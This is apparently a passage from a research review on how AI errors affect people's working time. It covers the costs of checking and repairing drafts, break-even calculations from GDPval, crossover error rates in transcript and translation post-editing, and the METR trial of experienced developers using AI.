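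The evidence that false answers slow some people down while accepting an error saves others time therefore comes from group averages. The evidence for the slowdown is fairly good, because the helpful and deceiving assistants differed only in whether their answers were true. The evidence for the time saving is less direct. Consultants and video viewers finished sooner and made more mistakes as groups, but the individuals who finished sooner may not be the ones who made more mistakes.

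Researchers would need to split the times by acceptance and also compare each person's time with their own time on similar questions without AI. The split alone would not show how much accepting or rejecting the advice had changed a person's time, because people who accept wrong advice may work quickly anyway.

Another approach is to vary people's trust at random. Lijo tried this with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. The model reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the original numbers. When told the true error rate, it caught every error. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief, out of a possible nine, and left wrong figures in 22.5% of the briefs. For every error it missed, it had not looked up a number that would have exposed the mistake.

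The model's instructions also specified the penalty for each look-up and each missed error, so the result may be a poor guide to how people behave. Researchers could run the same test on people by randomly assigning them to versions of the same assistant with different error rates, then timing every answer.

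## Why correcting an error can take longer than starting again

Someone who rejects a wrong AI answer still needs a correct one. They have already spent time on the AI's answer, and must now spend more repairing it, asking for another or doing the work themselves. The whole task can therefore take longer than it would have without AI.

### The steps of correction

Lijo imagines an analyst writing a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. With an AI, the analyst has to describe the brief, wait for a draft, read it, notice that something is wrong, find the faulty figure or sentence, decide whether to fix the draft or throw it away, fix it and check the result. In Lijo's example, all this takes 34 minutes, including correcting two wrong figures. Correction is quick there because the analyst can compare each figure with a filing and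 replace it without changing the rest. In other work, several of these steps take much longer.

The first difficulty is describing the task. People who work alone never have to put all their requirements into words. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which examines how people respond to unwanted output from an AI coding assistant, points out that users may judge it against expectations they have only partly expressed. They then find out what the request left out by reading the draft. Shorter requests save time at the start but can produce worse drafts. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

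Checking a figure in a finished draft can also mean repeating the calculation, because the reader, unlike the person who calculated it, may not know where it came from. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. People caught 82% of the figures with errors such as confused digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid answer. A reader can find the first two kinds of error by comparing numbers, but finding the third requires understanding the rules and applying them to the table, which is most of the original task.

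Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong figure and 55 seconds on a right one, so checking adds time even when the output is correct.

An analyst who finds a wrong revenue figure for the first company still doesn't know how many other errors there are. The analyst then has reason to check the other two companies more closely, so finding an error can make checking take longer.

Errors take especially long to correct when later parts of the work depend on them. A wrong revenue figure may affect a profit margin, a chart and the conclusion, and the analyst has to correct them all. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes drawing software designed to help users catch such errors early. Its AI turns a sketch into an animation by first grouping the pen strokes into objects and then giving each object a path. If it grouped a bird with the branch it was sitting on, the branch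 would move along the bird's path. The software therefore pauses after each stage so that the user can accept the AI's proposal, repair it or request another.

Eight people tested the software. They took a median of 36.7 seconds to finish the paths when they accepted the AI's proposal immediately and 92.7 seconds when they repaired it or requested another. Drawing the paths by hand took 157.9 seconds, so correction was still faster than starting from nothing. The 92.7-second figure comes from only four cases, and a misplaced path is easy to see and change. Still, these cases show that a flawed draft can save time when its errors are visible and separate.

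A repair can introduce new mistakes, so the last step is another check, covering both the repaired part and anything that depends on it.

### When a draft costs more time than it saves

When the AI's output may need repair, the formula for the time with AI becomes:

*time with AI = specifying + waiting + checking + repair*

Working with AI is slower when the time spent specifying the task, waiting for the draft, checking it and repairing it adds up to more than the task would take without AI. Checking includes reading the draft, finding its errors and inspecting any repairs. If a person throws the draft away and does the whole task themselves, the repair takes as long as the task would have taken without AI, so they finish later by the time they spent specifying, waiting and checking.

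This changes if the failed draft taught them something, such as where to find the data or how to organise the brief. Eight early adopters interviewed for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) said they threw away more than half of the code AI generated for them. People who used AI for ideas, advice or learning discarded code more often, and they may have got what they needed from code they never used. A failed draft can also slow people down if it gets them stuck in one way of thinking and they miss a better approach.

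Patwardhan and colleagues provide figures for a worked example. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and analysed 220 of them in detail. An expert took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, so it produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes.

An expert who accepts GPT-5's draft has therefore spent 113.5 minutes and saved 290.5. One who rejects it and does the task from scratch has spent 517.5 minutes, 28% more than without AI. Over many tasks, the average is:

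*average time with AI = 113.5 + (1 − share of usable drafts) × 404*

The average time with the AI equals 404 minutes when about 28% of drafts are usable (113.5 ÷ 404). If fewer are usable, the expert would finish sooner on average by ignoring the AI.

Patwardhan and colleagues counted an AI draft as usable if graders preferred it to the expert's own work. The table converts their results into minutes for two approaches. In the first, the expert requests one draft and does the work alone if it isn't usable. In the second, the expert keeps requesting drafts until one is usable.

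| Model | Usable drafts | Average time with one try | Average time with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 404 minutes | 404 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 882 minutes |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 382 minutes |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 317 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 291 minutes |

GPT-4o wrote drafts more than 300 times faster than the experts could, but using it would have slowed them down because they would have had to review so many bad drafts. With GPT-5, an expert who tried one draft would have finished in 11% less time.

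The figures for repeated tries are calculated as if each new draft had the same chance of being usable. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because people improve their requests and review later drafts faster. It could also be too optimistic, because the tasks on which the first draft failed are probably the hardest for the model, so a second draft would fail more often than average.

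Other assumptions make the AI look better than it may be in practice:

- The calculation includes no time for writing the request, because experts had already prepared complete instructions. If that took 30 minutes, about 36% of drafts would have to be usable to break even.
- It assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. It also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, although other experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses.
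- It multiplies an average success rate by an average task length. The models did better on short tasks than on long ones, where a usable draft would save the most time.

Some assumptions make the AI look worse. A draft can be usable even if it is no better than an expert's work, and the most common rating for GPT-5's losing drafts was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If experts had to redo only those drafts, roughly 18% of all drafts would fail and the average time would fall to about 185 minutes. The review time may also be an overestimate, because it comes from graders who compared at least two pieces of work and explained their choices.

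An expert could also repair a failed draft in less time than it would take to redo it. Lijo assumes the repair could take anywhere from no time to the full 404 minutes, and calculates that experts with GPT-5 would work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as without it. Even if no draft needed repair, they could exceed the upper limit only by reviewing faster.

The unaided time is also uncertain, because it is based on the experts' own reports. Other professionals checked those reports, but the paper's summary of the same 220 tasks gives a longer average of 9.49 hours. With that average, only about 20% of drafts would have to be usable to break even. Models newer than GPT-5 presumably produce more usable drafts, but they don't change the break-even share much, because it depends almost entirely on how long people take to review a draft and to do the task themselves.

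### How much checking is worthwhile

The GDPval calculation assumes that every draft gets a full review. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, models how long a person should spend checking, weighing the extra errors a longer check finds against the extra time it takes. Lijo has tested the model on AI reviewers but not on people.

The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

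*chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)*

Here *κ* (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error. If *κ* is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each additional minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before.

Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error found in time, and *c* the minutes needed to deal with one that escapes. Finding an error then saves *c* − *R* minutes. A person should keep checking for as long as the next minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute later, which gives:

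*checking threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)*

*optimal checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ checking threshold)*

If the AI's error rate is below the threshold, checking costs more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped error costs 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The formulas then give:

| AI's error rate | Optimal checking time | Drafts that still contain an error |
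|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better AI therefore saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of escaped errors until its error rate falls below the threshold, because a person who follows the formula responds to the improvement by checking less. Making errors easier to find does reduce that number. If the analyst's draft linked each figure to the right line of the filing and this halved the search time, the share of escaped errors would also fall by half.

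The formula works only if people know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose someone believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10%. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of their drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. They seem to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the additional errors cost about 46 minutes later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo's general formula for this loss, where *m* is the number of times by which the person underestimates the error rate, is:

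*cost of over-trust = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)*

It applies as long as the person still does some checking. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes, so it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much. Showing that an AI needs no checking takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

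The model assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. That is doubtful for errors the reader doesn't understand, such as the figures that broke the reporting rules in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Time spent on that task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did better once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The model also assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that repairs create no new ones.

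Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers only partly supports the model. When told the true error rate, the reviewers checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews they looked up either none of the nine figures or all nine, instead of increasing their effort gradually. Checking all nine caught every planted error, so the experiment could not test the prediction that a constant share of errors would go undetected.

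The model also predicts that people will check more when an error would have worse consequences. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that users reworked AI output more as the stakes rose, except in the highest-stakes category. In that category, they adapted and criticised the output less and focused more on understanding it. They may have felt less able to judge it, or may have checked it outside the conversation.

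### The price of an escaped error

People who save time with AI but let more errors through need to know whether the exchange is worthwhile. Lijo calculates the break-even price of an error as:

*break-even price = time saved per task ÷ additional escaped errors per task*

Unlike the checking model, this calculation doesn't depend on assumptions about how people search for errors. The AI saves time overall if dealing with an escaped error takes less than the break-even time.

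Lijo's figure of about 48 minutes for Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand problem comes from this formula. GPT-4 alone saved the consultants 6.8 minutes per task and added 13.9 wrong recommendations per 100 tasks, so the break-even time per added error is 6.8 ÷ 0.139, or about 49 minutes. With prompting guidance, the saving was 11.5 minutes and the increase was 24.5 per 100, so the break-even time is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes.

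Another consultant could redo the case without AI in 37.7 minutes. GPT-4 would therefore have saved time overall if someone had caught every wrong recommendation immediately and none had done any other damage. But a company that had already invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than the value of 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

### Why people don't simply discard a bad draft

Programmers often discard AI output. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, studied code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted and then edited. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or gone, rather than partly rewritten. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether deleting the code saved time.

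One reason people might keep a bad draft is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites Arkes and Blumer's classic 1985 work on it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) puts the amount by which a previous investment raises people's willingness to continue at about 35 percentage points. Both papers tested AI models, so they don't show how people treat a flawed AI draft.

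People may feel less attached to a draft they didn't write, but become more attached as they repair it. Liang and colleagues' data show no sign of this for code. When developers' first edit customised a completion, they then removed it 23% of the time, slightly more often than they removed completions as a first edit. But people might behave differently after a day's work on a report than after a few minutes of changes to code. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same flawed draft and randomly varying how long they had to work on it before they could start again.

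People can spend too long on repairs even without the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose an expert reviews GPT-5's draft of a task that would take 404 minutes without AI, and thinks the draft needs 90 minutes of repair. Repairing it is sensible. If the expert then finds another problem that also seems to need 90 minutes, repairing that is sensible too. After four such repairs, the expert has spent 473.5 minutes in total, longer than the task would have taken without AI, although each decision was reasonable at the time. In Becker and colleagues' trial with experienced programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), one developer said he had "wasted at least an hour" on an AI solution before undoing all the changes and solving the problem himself.

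People may not notice how much effort it takes to correct an AI's errors. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) reports that collaborations with identical quality ratings could require very different amounts of work from the user, and that users' own ratings did not consistently reflect the difference.

People may also be less likely to report an error if they then have to correct it. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to supply the right value whenever they marked an AI figure as wrong. These participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). This fits Lijo's model, in which checking is less worthwhile when errors are harder to correct, but participants may also have marked fewer figures as wrong because they were unsure of the right values.

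Someone who rejects an AI draft can repair it by hand or ask the AI for another. Trinh and colleagues' participants said they repaired small, local errors by hand, partly because a new version might have spoiled the parts that were right. They asked for a new version when the whole movement was wrong and the problem was easy to describe, such as an object moving in the wrong direction. In all three cases where someone began by asking for a new version, one request was not enough. One person asked for a second version, and in the other two cases the participant finished the repair by hand.

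Repeated requests may also become less effective. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how well language models repaired their own faulty code over successive attempts. Most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem could improve the results. Most of the models were small or are now outdated, and part of the decline may have occurred because the problems still unsolved after several attempts were the hardest.

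## Editing flawed transcripts, translations and labels

The GDPval calculation combined separate figures for how long experts take to review a draft and how long they say the whole task takes. Transcription allows a more direct test. Researchers can compare one person correcting a machine's transcript with another typing out the same recording from scratch, and they can choose how many mistakes the machine's transcript contains.

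They usually measure the mistakes as a *word error rate*:

*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript*

If a speaker says 100 words and the software gets 20 wrong, leaves out 6 and adds 4, the rate is 30%.

### A crossover near 30%

Typing captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people can take more than five times the length of the recording. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would be quicker if they started from a draft made by speech recognition software. Their main study had 160 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Gaur (2015) had already presented this work under the same title.

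The workers transcribed one-minute clips from TED talks. One group of 16 typed them from scratch, and nine other groups of 16 edited drafts with word error rates between 15% and 55%. Gaur produced the drafts by changing how thoroughly the speech recogniser searched for possible wordings, so the errors were real recognition errors rather than random substitutions. The finished transcripts had to have a word error rate below 10%, so workers couldn't save time by leaving a bad draft uncorrected.

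Editing a draft was faster than typing from scratch when the draft's error rate was below about 30%, and slower above that. Editing time rose until the error rate reached about 45%, then fell because more workers gave up on the draft. The share of workers who deleted and retyped large parts of the text was 7.1% when the error rate was below 30% and 42.5% when it was above 50%.

Drafts with an error rate between 30% and 45% were therefore the worst to receive, because they were too poor to save time but most people still edited them. Gaur reports that 12.3% of workers cleared the text across all drafts with an error rate under 50%. If the nine error rates were evenly spaced, this implies about one worker in six for drafts between 30% and 50%.

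Workers may not realise that a draft is useless because they can see its mistakes but not how long they would have taken without it. Editing is also more demanding than it looks, because an editor has to listen, read, compare the two and correct the text, while a typist mostly writes down what they hear. Some of the software's errors sound like the right word, which makes them easy to accept. In the logs, people first corrected words in place, then added new words without removing the old ones, and finally deleted what was left. Many presumably spent some time on repairs before typing the passage anyway.

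In a second study, 16 people each worked with drafts of different quality, and the crossover was again at about 30%. According to a later review of the paper, participants who had seen good drafts were less willing to abandon poor ones. If so, software that is usually accurate could lead people to spend too long correcting the occasional bad transcript.

The 30% figure is approximate. The study tested nine error rates from 15% to 55%, which would be five points apart if evenly spaced, with only 16 people at each rate.

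### A crossover near 70%

Sperber, Neubig and colleagues also used TED talks in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* and arrived at a much higher figure. Their nine participants ranged from trained transcribers to online workers with no higher education. They worked on the 461 segments, of 15 words at most, for which the speech recogniser had the lowest confidence. The researchers rotated the methods so that each segment was transcribed with every method, by a different person each time.

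Besides typing and ordinary editing, the researchers tested a method they call retyping. The draft appears above an empty box, with doubtful words in red, and the transcriber types every word again. The last column of the table is calculated from their statistical model and leaves out a small allowance for difficult words.

| Method | Word error rate of the result | Time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft, uncorrected | 17.6% | – |
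| Typing from nothing | 21.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| Editing the draft | 13.1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Editing, with doubtful words in red | 13.4% | 2.6 seconds |
| Retyping with the draft in view | 14.4% | 4.5 seconds |

All nine people were faster when they edited the machine's draft than when they typed from scratch. Transcripts typed from scratch were also worse than the machine's unedited draft, mainly because of the online workers. A flawed draft can therefore improve accuracy as well as speed, at least when the passage is hard to hear and the draft is mostly right.

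The model also shows how a crossover arises. Typing from nothing took a fixed 0.91 seconds per word plus 3.90 seconds for the typing itself. Editing took a fixed 1.81 seconds per word, because people had to check the draft and find their way around it, plus 3.90 seconds for each word they had to type. Editing and typing take equally long when:

*share of words to be typed = 1 − (extra fixed time for editing ÷ typing time per word)*

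With these figures, the share is 1 − (0.90 ÷ 3.90), or about 77%. Sperber and colleagues estimated 67% using a simpler version of the model. Both figures are largely extrapolations, because people had to change only about 18% of the words on average.

### Why the crossover moves

The error rate at which a machine's draft stops saving time differs between studies. Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018), in *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, timed the parliament's editors as they prepared 239 speeches for publication. The editors normally start from a transcript typed by a contractor. They took 1.52 seconds per word with a machine's transcript and 1.32 with a contractor's. Fong and colleagues estimate that the two times would be equal if the editors had to change 12.6% of the machine's words, rather than the 24% they actually changed.

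That comparison is with a human draft, so it doesn't show when typing from scratch would be quicker. It also counts only the editors' time. The machine added a fifth of a second per word to their work but completely replaced the contractor's, so the parliament may well have saved labour overall.

*What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) describes a small test with 100 Portuguese clips, meant to represent transcription by a native speaker who understands everything on first hearing. The transcriber worked at 6.7 characters per second both without a draft and with one that had 27% of its characters wrong. The draft's word error rate was presumably higher, since one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

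| Study | What editing the machine's draft is compared with | Errors at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues | Typing from nothing | About 30% of words |
| Sperber and colleagues | Typing from nothing | About 67% of words |
| *What shall we do with an hour of data?* | Typing from nothing | Near 27% of characters |
| Fong and colleagues | Editing a contractor's transcript | 12.6% of words |

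**Unaided speed.** A fast typist has less to gain from a draft. By the formula above, someone who types a word in 1.3 seconds instead of 3.9, but spends the same extra 0.9 seconds per word on checking, has a crossover at 31%, close to the figure in Gaur and colleagues' study. Sperber and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Akita and colleagues in which professional stenographers said they would rather type from scratch once the error rate passed 25%. That figure is a stated preference, not a measured time, but a low threshold is what one would expect from people who type for a living.

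If checking for errors took three times as long per word, the crossover for the slower typist would also drop to 31%. Sperber and colleagues' participants worked on short segments and could click on any of them to hear it again, which probably made errors quick to find. Someone who knows the speaker may also need less time to check. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022) reports that transcribers could work with a draft that had a 36% error rate almost as quickly as with a better one. They had already spent nearly 40 hours correcting transcripts of the same man's English.

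A draft with 30% of its words wrong may have one ruined passage or a mistake in every third or fourth word. An editor can easily delete and retype a ruined passage and then only check the rest, but has to stop again and again for scattered mistakes. In Sperber and colleagues' recordings, the errors were clustered, mostly in segments the software flagged as doubtful. About 21% of the words were wrong in those segments, and 2.5% in the rest. By sending only the doubtful segments to people, the researchers could leave nearly half of the words unchecked, though the errors in those words remained.

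Well-hidden errors make editing look fast if a study accepts whatever people hand in, but make it slow if the study requires an accurate transcript, as Gaur and colleagues' did up to a point. This difference may explain part of the gap between 30% and 67%, since the edited transcripts in Sperber and colleagues' study still had an error rate of 13%.

Error percentages can mean different things. In *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*, Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger (2022) planted a mistake in 33% of the phrases that people dictated. One wrong word, such as "train" in place of "trip", was enough to make a phrase count as faulty, so far fewer than a third of the words were wrong. Speed fell only from 120 to 116 words per minute, which could be chance with 12 participants.

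For these reasons, a team that edits contracts or program code can't assume that a draft is worth having whenever less than 30% of it is wrong. It would have to time its own people editing its own drafts.

### Errors that stay in the transcript

Sperber and colleagues found that people missed more errors when a draft contained more. People who typed from scratch also did worse on the recordings that were hard for software, so the difficulty of the recordings explains part of this. But the effect was stronger for people who edited a draft. Retyping the draft instead of editing it reduced the effect. At draft error rates above 20% to 30%, retyping left fewer mistakes than editing, probably because people can't skim over a word they have to type. But retyping took almost as long as typing from scratch, so it saved little time.

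Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026), in *Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?*, examined which errors remain after people correct a draft transcript. Eleven transcribers typed one extract of recorded Italian conversation from scratch and later corrected a draft of another that OpenAI's Whisper had produced. They always corrected nonsense words such as "diabetto" for "diabete" (diabetes). They seem to have been more willing to accept a wrong word when it was a real one, such as "ovunque" (everywhere) for "comunque" (anyway). The evidence for this comes from only about 600 words.

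Accuracy was a little better with Whisper. The average word error rate, measured against a transcript revised by an expert, was 22.1% with Whisper's draft and 25.6% without it. Seven of the eleven transcribers did better with the draft, including three beginners with high error rates, who improved by 7 to 10 percentage points each.

In a study by Simonotti and colleagues, eleven people transcribed an average of 296 seconds of audio in a two-hour session from scratch and 244 seconds in a two-hour session with a Whisper draft. Only four covered more with the draft, although everyone used it in the second session, when practice should have made them faster. Part of the draft session was spent preparing Whisper's output, mainly assigning the words to speakers. A fair comparison has to include assigning speakers, because it is part of the work of using such a draft. Simonotti and colleagues conclude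 that Whisper made people faster, based on a statistical model that allows for the type of conversation and for differences between people, but their own figures cast doubt on this.

How many errors remain also depends on who edits the draft. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that machine drafts could halve the project's transcription time without lowering quality, but warns that inexperienced or careless transcribers may leave some of the software's mistakes in. In *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, a trained transcriber who was not a native speaker of Portuguese reduced the share of wrong characters from 27% to 17%, so the final transcript still had more than half as many errors as the draft.

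### Translations

Translators call the correction of machine output *post-editing*. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of tools that highlight probable errors in machine translations, received mostly favourable comments about post-editing from professional translators. Many said that it is good for productivity and repetitive work, and one thought it better than translating from scratch when a text has to be consistent. Another found the results unnatural.

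These are impressions, and people in Yu and colleagues' experiments expected AI to save far more time than it did. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to time different translators on the same passage, with some editing a machine translation and others translating from scratch. Judges would also have to rate the results without knowing which method produced each one.

There is little reason to expect the crossover for translations to be the same as for transcripts. A transcriber knows what a sentence should say from hearing it, but a translator has to understand it and work out how to say it in another language. That usually takes longer than typing, so a usable draft could save more time. But a passage has many acceptable translations, so an editor also has to decide whether an awkward sentence is bad enough to change. An editor who rewrites every sentence to suit their own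 style could easily lose the time the draft had saved.

Editors also differ in which errors they are likely to notice. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) has two groups correct machine translations of texts about language technology: specialists in that field, and linguists and translators. The specialists should know the concepts, while the translators should know what reads well in the target language. If a fluent sentence contains a mistranslated technical term, a translator may miss an error that a specialist would easily spot. The translator would then finish sooner but produce a worse text.

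### Labels

People who prepare data for research or for training AI models often add labels as well as words, and starting from a machine's suggested labels may save them little time. The language-revival study timed people as they marked which parts of a 30-minute recording were in which language and then transcribed the English. By hand, the marking apparently took 85.5 minutes and the transcribing 91.5. With machine suggestions, the marking took 82.5 minutes and the transcribing 59.3. The software cut the transcribing time by 35% but the marking time by less than 4%, perhaps because checking where a language begins and ends still means listening to almost everything.

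Corrected labels can also keep the machine's way of dividing up the material. Simonotti and colleagues' transcribers had to split the conversation into units. Those who started from scratch made more and shorter units than those who started from Whisper's output, which tends to come in long pieces. Neither division is simply wrong, but a linguist who counts the units would get a different number depending on how the transcriber had started.

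The same transcribers also marked where two people spoke at once, which Whisper did not do for them. The four more experienced transcribers made 26 mistakes in these labels when they typed from scratch and 15 when they had a draft, possibly because the draft left them more attention to spare. The seven beginners made 61 without a draft and 60 with one, though fewer of their mistakes were severe with the draft. They also covered less audio with the draft, so their mistakes per minute rose from about 2.0 to 2.5. The recordings were different in the two sessions, so these changes may have little to do with the draft.

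Labels can be harder to correct than words if they depend on a rulebook, as the greenhouse gas figures did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A wrong suggestion may look reasonable to someone who hasn't worked through the rules.

### Current error rates

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since Gaur and colleagues' study, in which the best drafts had a word error rate of 15%. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes 30% as a threshold that current systems can reliably beat. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, writes that people routinely quote a rate of about 5% in 2026, but that real conversations give worse results than the clean, read speech in the usual tests.

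For clear recordings, editing should now be much faster than typing. Based on Sperber and colleagues' figures, editing a draft with 5% of its words wrong would take about 2.0 seconds per word, compared with 4.8 for typing. A perfect draft would save only another 0.2 seconds per word, because the editor would still have to listen and read. Fong and colleagues reach a similar result for the Icelandic parliament, where editing a contractor's transcript took 2.66 times the length of the speech and editing a flawless machine transcript would still take 2.56 times.

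People can speak up to ten times as fast as they type, so an ordinary typist can't write live captions from scratch and can only correct the machine's text or leave it alone. People who correct captions tend to focus on the errors that most affect the meaning, which can make the text more useful than its error rate would lead one to expect.

Correcting a software transcript of a difficult recording may still take about as long as transcribing it by hand. Simonotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gorisch and Schmidt in which the two methods took about the same time and effort. People in that study did not transcribe the same audio both ways, so one method may have been used on easier recordings, but who did the transcribing mattered more than whether they had a draft.

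## Programming with AI tools that make mistakes

Errors in code can be harder to notice than errors in a transcript, which a transcriber can often hear. Faulty code can look right, run normally and even pass its tests, so a programmer may spend a long time finding the mistake or never find it. The best-known trial of AI in programming timed developers' ordinary work with and without AI. Those times included any time lost to the AI's errors, but the trial didn't measure the effect of the errors separately.

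### Experienced developers with and without AI

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who work on large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each on average.

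The researchers randomly assigned 136 issues to allow AI and 110 to forbid it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They could save little time by submitting poor work, because other developers normally reviewed the code before adding it to the project. The recorded times include the time spent on changes after this review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

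Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI proposed. After rejecting one, they tried a different prompt or gave up and undid the changes. All of them said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line. In screen recordings of 44 issues, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

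Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. At these rates, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output takes about 11 of the 119 minutes. Without that work, the issue would still take 108 minutes, so it can explain only part of the slowdown. The 11 minutes are also only a rough guide to the time lost to errors, because they include checking code that was right and leave out writing new prompts and much of the testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately.

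### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues randomized access to AI, not the correctness of its code, so they can't say how much of the slowdown came from errors. They considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- **Too much optimism about AI.** Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was saving them time.
- **Familiarity with the project.** AI slowed developers more on types of issue they knew well and on issues for which they needed little documentation. One developer who was new to a technique estimated that AI had saved him three hours.
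- **Large, complex projects.** Developers said AI did worse in these. One had to find and remove odd changes it had made in other parts of the code.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers rejected most of the AI's proposals, often after spending time reviewing, testing or modifying them.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The AI didn't know, for example, that a particular line had to stay because it kept the program compatible with older data.

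Complex projects and unwritten knowledge presumably slowed developers down partly by making the AI's code worse, so they help explain the errors. Familiarity instead limits how much time AI can save, because an expert who already knows what to change can finish quickly alone.

The evidence on ten other possible causes was mixed, unclear or missing:

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The experiment encouraged people to use AI too much | Some developers said it did, but the slowdown did not clearly depend on this |
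| The issues were unrepresentative | They were ordinary work, but shorter than usual |
| Developers did more on each issue with AI | They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the work, which could be chance |
| Developers chose the order of their work | Nobody reported leaving the AI issues until they were tired |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | Possible, but nobody raised it during recruitment |
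| Developers accepted slower work because it was easier | Reports were mixed, though 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First versions were worse with AI | Their quality looked similar, and the difference in later fixes could be chance |
| Developers lacked skill with AI tools | There was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
| Waiting for the AI took time | It took about 4% of their time |
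| A better setup could have improved the AI's answers | Cursor makes limited use of the models, but other studies with similar limits found that AI saved time |

The researchers found evidence against the remaining six possible explanations for the slowdown: an unfamiliar editor, breaking the rules on AI use, unfinished issues, inaccurate time reports, the choice of statistical method, and outdated models. For example, the slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own reports on the same issues.

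Becker and colleagues call their evidence about causes speculative, because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably. They also say AI may save time for other developers or on smaller, newer projects. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI.

### Why developers thought AI had saved time

Before the trial, developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have estimated 80 minutes with it, but they actually needed 119. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

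The developers predicted reasonably well which issues would take longest. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the issues where they expected it to save the most time. But they misjudged its overall effect, which is hard to notice because nobody does the same issue both with and without AI.

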